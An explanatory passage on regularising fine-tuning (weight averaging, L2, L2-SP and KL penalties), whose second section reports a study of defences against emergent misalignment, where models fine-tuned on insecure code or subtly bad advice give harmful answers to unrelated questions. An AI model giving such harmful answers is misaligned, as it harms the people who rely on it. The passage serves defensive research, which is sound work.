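### Fine-tuning starts from chosen weights

Fine-tuning is ordinary training from an initialisation that already contains useful knowledge. In linear regression, the part of a random initialisation that training leaves unchanged adds error. After pretraining, however, the part that fine-tuning leaves unchanged may contain most of the model's knowledge.

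Averaging the weights of several models works much better when they start from the same pretrained model. When Kim and colleagues averaged models pretrained from scratch in separate runs, accuracy was close to random guessing. When they averaged eight models that had all continued training from the same pretrained Llama model on mathematical text, accuracy was 41.3%, slightly above the 40.6% from averaging the models' outputs. Models from different random starts may order their hidden units differently, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units, a problem that a shared pretrained start avoids.

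An ordinary L2 penalty pulls weights towards zero and, given enough time, erases pretrained knowledge that the new data do not support. Fine-tuning usually has too few steps and too low a learning rate for that to happen. One run by Han and colleagues made three passes over 395,000 mathematics problems, in about 18,500 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. Even λ = 1 would shrink an unused weight by only about 9% over that run. Kim and colleagues found that weight decay did not help when they continued training the Llama model.

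The penalty called L2-SP, for "starting point", pulls towards the pretrained weights w_pre instead:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_pre‖²

Like the penalty centred on the initial weights in linear regression, it preserves the leftover, which can be an advantage after pretraining. But the distance between weights is only a rough measure of how much a model's outputs have changed. Rescaling a ReLU unit can move the weights far without changing any output, and a small movement in a sensitive direction can change many outputs.

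A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty measures the change in the outputs directly. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities q and the fine-tuned model gives them p, the penalty at one position is

λ Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the tokens. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the new model often chooses tokens that the original considered nearly impossible. Suppose the fine-tuning data always demand one particular token and λ = 0.1. If the original model gave that token a probability of 10%, the penalised optimum is 99.96%, so the penalty hardly matters. If the original probability was one in a million, the optimum is only 69%, and for one in a trillion it is 37%.

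### Testing penalties against unwanted changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. After training on code with hidden security flaws, for example, some models give harmful answers to everyday questions, a problem known as emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty and other defences prevent it. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on four sets of harmful examples: insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. Each figure comes from a single run, and the KL penalty used λ = 0.1.

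| Fine-tuning data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Questions like the training data, no penalty | Questions like the training data, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about nine tenths of the harmful answers to general questions. It also weakened what the model learned from the training examples, which is a drawback here because the aim was to confine the change to the narrow task. On the medical data, λ = 0.01 left learning intact but only lowered the rate of harmful answers to general questions to 15.4%, while λ = 0.3 lowered that rate to zero but also reduced the narrow behaviour from 51.7% to 6.6%.

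A penalty on the squared distance between the two models' internal features had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. Since the results barely changed across that range, a much stronger penalty might still work. Kaczér and colleagues did not test L2-SP, so their results are not evidence for or against penalising the distance between weights.

The KL penalty reduced performance most when a harmless task required answers that the original model would hardly ever give. In one set of exercises, the arithmetic symbols changed meaning, so that + might stand for multiplication. On the three altered versions, the model got 30% to 38% of answers correct after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% to 1% with the KL penalty. The calculation with very unlikely tokens may explain this gap, since the original model was presumably almost certain of the usual meanings.

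On more natural tasks, the penalty reduced performance less or not at all. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with λ = 0.1, but fell to 61% with λ = 1.

Mixing in a small amount of ordinary training data often did better than the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that misaligned models found much harder to predict than the original model did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of such data cut harmful general answers by about 94% on average and barely affected performance on the narrow task. They also cite evidence that a little further training without the KL penalty can bring the broad misbehaviour back.
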